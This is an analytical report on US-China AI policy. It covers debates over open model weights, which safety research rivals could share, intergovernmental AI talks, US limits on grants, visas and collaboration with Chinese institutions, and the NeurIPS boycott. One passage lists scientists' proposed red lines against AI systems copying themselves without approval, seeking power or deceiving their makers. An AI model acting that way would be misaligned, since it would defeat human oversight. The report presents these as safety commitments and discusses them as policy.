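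Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, took nearly the opposite view in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that closing American models to keep them from China would fail, because China is good at espionage and a model can fit on a thumb drive. He said closed models would leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small firms went without. But a year later, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

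Each position suits its author's business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free Chinese ones, while Meta gained when outsiders improved Llama. I think it matters more whether labs can keep their model weights from a determined state. If theft is easy, as Zuckerberg argues, that is at least as good a reason to improve security as to give the weights away. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but points out that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead of a few months in models might not amount to military dominance, which also depends on things like manufacturing, energy and alliances.

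### Which safety research rivals can share

Amodei's plan assumes that the United States can work with China on safety without giving away much else. This isn't obviously true, because some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, training a model on human judgements of its answers makes harmful answers less likely, but also makes the model a much better product.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ask which kinds of safety research are least dangerous for rivals to do together. They weigh four risks: joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

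| Area | What partners would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agree on safety procedures and on how to report incidents | A country bends the standards to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | A partner turns them to other uses or tampers with them |
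| Evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | Tests for weapons-related skills reveal secret knowledge |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Verification mostly confirms what one side already claims about its own system, so it needn't reveal how to build a better one. Protocols are written records of what both sides already know. This kind of narrow cooperation has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and each country was safer if the other had them.

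A partner in developing verification tools might secretly build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That is a good argument for openness in this field, since neither government would trust a verification tool that only the other could inspect.

Their conclusion is plausible but limited. They assess the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work, so an area can score well because little of value would be shared. The more useful forms of verification are also immature. Methods for proving how software will behave don't yet work for language models, and secure ways to measure computing power are at an early stage. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so the paper is a better guide to what Western researchers would feel safe sharing than to what Chinese officials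 would accept.

### What scientists and governments have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed fairly easily on broad aims. Since October 2023 they have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. In Venice that September they called for emergency planning between states and for research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines that outsiders could check. The participants speak for themselves, and their statements do not bind any government or company.

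Agreements between governments have been limited. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the risks of AI call for international cooperation. The United States and China also took part in a 30-country scientific report on AI safety, which summarised existing research.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic on chips, helped lead the American delegation.

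In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. China co-sponsored the US-led resolution in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led one in July on helping poorer countries build up their AI abilities. Neither is binding or covers military AI. The year's most concrete result came in November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

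Talks resumed under President Donald Trump. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that a discussion of AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 ended with nothing signed. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

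The incident channel is close to what Bucknall and colleagues had in mind when they suggested shared reporting standards. They argued that partners would first have to define an incident and settle what information to share, and with whom. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it still isn't clear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

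Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

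## Limits on grants, visas and conferences since 2025, and China's response

While the US and China were arranging talks on AI in 2026, American agencies were drafting much tighter limits on scientists who work with China. A National Science Foundation (NSF) rule would bar the agency's funds, a major source of support for academic computer science, from joint work with institutions on US restricted lists. A White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rule would bar all federal grants from supporting joint work with China. As of early December 2026, neither rule is in force.

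### The NSF ban

NSF used to weigh collaborations one at a time. In 2024 its research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, introduced a scheme for judging the security risk of grant proposals and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk", as Mervis (2026) recalls in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. On 8 July 2026 NSF dropped that approach for restricted entities. Its letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced a flat ban to match the Pentagon's approach.

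When applying for a grant, a university and the project's senior researchers would have to certify that they comply. While the grant lasts, those researchers could not collaborate on the funded work with a restricted entity or its employees. They also could not hold a post at a restricted entity or accept research money from one, even for unrelated work. The university would have to find and fix any breach before spending NSF's money.

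The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that universities submitting a wrong certificate could face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid out because of false statements. Scientists who saw the China Initiative bring criminal cases over grant forms will probably be wary of a new one.

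Mervis says the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. The lists name hundreds, including Nanjing University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026). But the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), in *多所中国高校被封杀* (2026), could not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University listed under their own names. Those five do a large share of China's best academic AI research, so the ban would probably leave more room for joint work in AI than in aerospace, where Beihang has been on a US list since 2001.

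Researchers may be too cautious to use that room. *General Research Security Requirements*, guidance from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, counts twelve lists that change often and urges staff to consult the institute's compliance office before starting or continuing any international collaboration.

NSF planned to start the ban on 1 October, along with new guidance on grants, but more than 3,200 comments on the draft guidance slowed the process. The agency published a revised draft on 28 October and took further comments until 27 November. Knott (2026) reports in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that it removed the parts that depended on OMB's unfinished rule, such as wider powers to cancel grants. NSF kept the ban on restricted entities, and FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, thanked it for tying the ban to named lists and for protecting conferences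 where scientists exchange information openly. Research groups were still asking for changes on 4 December, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*.

### Whether co-authorship counts

NSF's July letter did not define "collaboration", so it is unclear whether the term covers co-authoring a paper with a former student who worked on the project in Boston, then took a job at Nanjing University and is listed under the new address.

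华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Mervis's article, quotes Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities. He notes that co-authorship isn't always collaboration, but that NIH, the medical research funder, treats it as one sign of collaboration. RPI tells its researchers not to assume that their usual publication practices will remain acceptable.

NIH and NASA have begun restricting foreign co-authors without issuing formal guidance. Officials have told grantees individually, and some NIH grantees say the agency asked them to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their progress reports, according to SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*, an extract from a report in *Science*. The restrictions affect a lot of ordinary science, since 30% of NIH-funded papers in 2017 had both American and foreign authors.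 They also give scientists a reason to leave a foreign colleague's name off a paper, which would be unfair to the colleague and bad for security, because congressional investigators found the Pentagon's joint projects with Chinese defence laboratories by reading author lists.

### The OMB proposal

OMB and 41 other agencies published a proposal on 29 May 2026 to rewrite the general rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). One of its many clauses would bar federal funds from supporting any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or entity, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). China is the most important of the covered countries,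 which also include Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The law firm Dorsey explains that a covered entity can be one that such a country owns or controls, or one with ties to its military, intelligence or security services. The ban would cover research, travel and a grant's share of overhead costs. OMB modeled its clause on the Wolf Amendment but extended it to multilateral work, which Wolf had wanted to exempt. Zhang (2026) warns in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that the ban could end federal grant funding for major scientific collaborations.

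| | NSF ban | OMB proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Money covered | NSF grants and contracts | All federal grants |
| Forbidden partners | Institutions on named US lists, and their employees | Covered countries, and entities they own or control or that have military or security ties |
| An unlisted Chinese state university | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised draft | Blocked by Congress until 11 December |

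Suppose a chemist at an American university has an NSF grant and wants to write a paper with Omar Yaghi. Yaghi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at Berkeley, and Tsinghua University announced that it had hired him shortly before NSF published its letter. Under the NSF ban, the chemist's university would check whether Tsinghua is on any of the twelve lists. Mervis reports that it isn't, so the work could go ahead. But if Yaghi brought in a colleague employed by Nanjing University, which is on a list, the chemist could no longer use the grant for the project.

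The OMB proposal would block the project from the start. Tsinghua is a state university, so it almost certainly counts as an entity that China's government owns or controls. The chemist could in principle work with Yaghi using private money, but federal overhead payments help fund most American university laboratories, and it would be hard to show that none of that money had supported the project.

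Section 157 of a stopgap funding law bars OMB from issuing the proposed rule, or any substantially similar one, through 11 December. The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The American Institute of Biological Sciences wants Congress to extend the block and make clear that it also binds individual agencies, some of which are writing parts of the rule into their own policies (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026).

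Those votes show little about what legislators think of working with China. The law also kept the government open, and the OMB rule would let political appointees overrule peer reviewers, which angers scientists who have never had a Chinese co-author. The public comments on the rule are also hard to interpret. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) reports that The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of the nearly half a million comments and found about 88% negative. People who write to OMB mostly have a complaint, which could be about any part of the rule.

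### Bills in Congress

The US defence act for 2025 bars Pentagon money from universities that do fundamental research with institutions on one of the Pentagon's lists, and the act for 2026 extended the restrictions, according to AAU, an association of leading research universities.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants stricter limits. His SAFE Research Act would have cut off federal funding to scientists who had worked with hostile foreign institutions in the previous five years, and it explicitly counted co-authorship as working together. The House added it to the 2026 defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December 2025.

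He has since backed a narrower bill. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, which also has a Senate version, would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with institutions on US restricted lists. It would apply only to work the award pays for, not to a scientist's past collaborations. A May 2026 draft of such legislation counts joint laboratories, visiting posts, shared supervision of students and anything else an agency head chooses to include as collaboration. That discretion would leave scientists almost as uncertain as NSF's letter did.

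### The arguments over a blanket ban

Moolenaar calls NSF's policy "commendable and commonsense". In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, he argued that federal money should not support work with Chinese institutions that are security risks or human rights abusers, and that every agency should follow NSF and the Pentagon. Some Democrats share his concern. Representative Ro Khanna told the committee that the Chinese military must not be able to turn American research in quantum technology or sensitive AI into weapons, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

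Peter Michelson, one of the Stanford physicists behind the 2023 protest letter, thinks the NSF and OMB rules would only harm American science. His colleague Steven Kivelson depended on computing resources from collaborators in China for a recent paper on quantum materials (Asian American Scholar Forum, 2025). Kivelson told China Daily that losing direct contact with Chinese experimentalists would hurt his work even more than losing his fellow theorists there.

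Moolenaar's case is stronger on subsidy than on secrecy, since taxpayers can object to funding work with Chinese weapons laboratories even if everyone can read the resulting paper. Kivelson's example doesn't answer that objection, because nobody has suggested that his partners build weapons. But it counts heavily against OMB's version, which would treat nearly all of China's leading universities as off limits simply because the state owns them.

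Denis Simon, a former executive vice-chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, expects Moolenaar to keep pressing for names to be added to the lists now that NSF has tied its policy to them. Each addition means more checking for already busy universities. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, estimated in 2025 that research regulations had grown by about 170% in a decade, largely for security reasons, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2025).

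The Quincy Institute, which favours engagement with China, has instead proposed a tiered system in which open work with little security value goes ahead normally and controls tighten as the work becomes more sensitive. A proof about why neural networks learn would then be treated differently from a system for guiding drones, even if the partners on both projects worked at the same university. The tiers would be hard to assign, however, because AI methods often have both civilian and military uses. A list of forbidden institutions is cruder but much quicker to apply.

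Much of the practical disagreement is about whether restrictions should depend only on who employs the research partner or also on the subject of the research. Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, a debate from November 2026, presents a broader choice between becoming more open and more closed.

### Visas and public opinion

Visa rules affect people who may never apply for an American grant. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. He didn't define either group, but AI would plausibly count as a critical field.

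In August 2025 Trump changed his position and said that the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. The next month he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee could make those students much more expensive to hire after they graduated.

About 266,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2024–25, more than a quarter fewer than at the 2019 peak. Most of that decline came before Rubio's announcement, so the announcement can't be the main cause, though it may still deter future AI students.

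The American public is friendlier to China than these policies might suggest. In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans whether, in dealing with the rise of China's power, the United States should "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement" or "actively work to limit the growth of China's power". About 53% chose cooperation, up from 40% a year earlier. The question wasn't about science, though, and someone could want friendly relations but still oppose funding research with the Chinese military.

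### The NeurIPS boycott

Governments decide on grants and visas. Scientists run their own conferences, but organisers based in the United States must still follow American law. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook with a rule against serving sanctioned institutions and a link to a broad US sanctions database. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. On 27 March the organisers apologised and narrowed the rule to the SDN list, the US Treasury's list of people and organisations that Americans generally may not deal with.

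The choice of list matters because the lists carry different restrictions. Huawei is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts the export of American technology to it. A listing there doesn't stop a company's staff from presenting a paper that anyone can read. By linking to a broader database, NeurIPS had threatened to exclude researchers it could legally accept.

The engineering society IEEE had made a similar mistake in 2019. Days after Huawei went on the Entity List, IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers, although they could still submit papers and attend meetings. The restriction had some logic, because reviewers read research before it is public, when the export exception for published work might not yet apply. Chinese scientists protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from two editorial boards. IEEE lifted the restriction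 in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

China had far more leverage over NeurIPS than a single company had over IEEE. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample, 41% of NeurIPS authors worked in China. The conference received about 21,600 papers that year and used about 20,500 reviewers. If the same share of reviewers worked in China and all refused to review, the remaining reviewers' workload would rise by about 70%. If researchers in China also withheld their papers, the workload would stay roughly the same as before the boycott, but NeurIPS would lose a large part of the field it is supposed to represent.

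Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated body, refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists. This mainly penalises Chinese researchers, especially young ones who need a well-known publication to get funding. They can still submit papers, and companies hiring AI engineers can value those papers as much as before. But the policy gives Chinese scientists a reason to send their best work elsewhere, even though the organisers have corrected the error.

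### China's openness and its own limits

China officially presents itself as the defender of open science in this dispute. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in the Chinese government's science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, attacks NSF's policy. The experts in the Global Times article think American restrictions will not fatally damage Chinese science and may backfire. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

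Beijing is less open with its own data and people. Since 2018 it has required government-funded scientists to give their data to their institutions before publishing it in foreign journals. Companies need a security review to send abroad any data the state considers important. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations and conference papers. American agencies have also limited access to data. In April 2025 NIH barred researchers in China and five other countries from its controlled-access databases, as Phoenix notes.

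Chinese AI staff also face limits on travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. Other reports that spring described DeepSeek holding some employees' passports. Beijing apparently worries, as American security officials do, about knowledge leaking to the rival country. It accepts DeepSeek's public release of its model weights but seems less willing to let the people who know how to make the next model talk to foreigners.

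Some Chinese scholars are more willing than the state newspapers to accept that security sets limits on collaboration. In *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*, Chen (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University want continuous dialogue and clear boundaries between security and development. American universities have been asking NSF for something fairly similar. Beijing would have to set clear boundaries too, because an American group can't plan a joint project without knowing whether its Chinese partners will be free to share their data or travel to a meeting.
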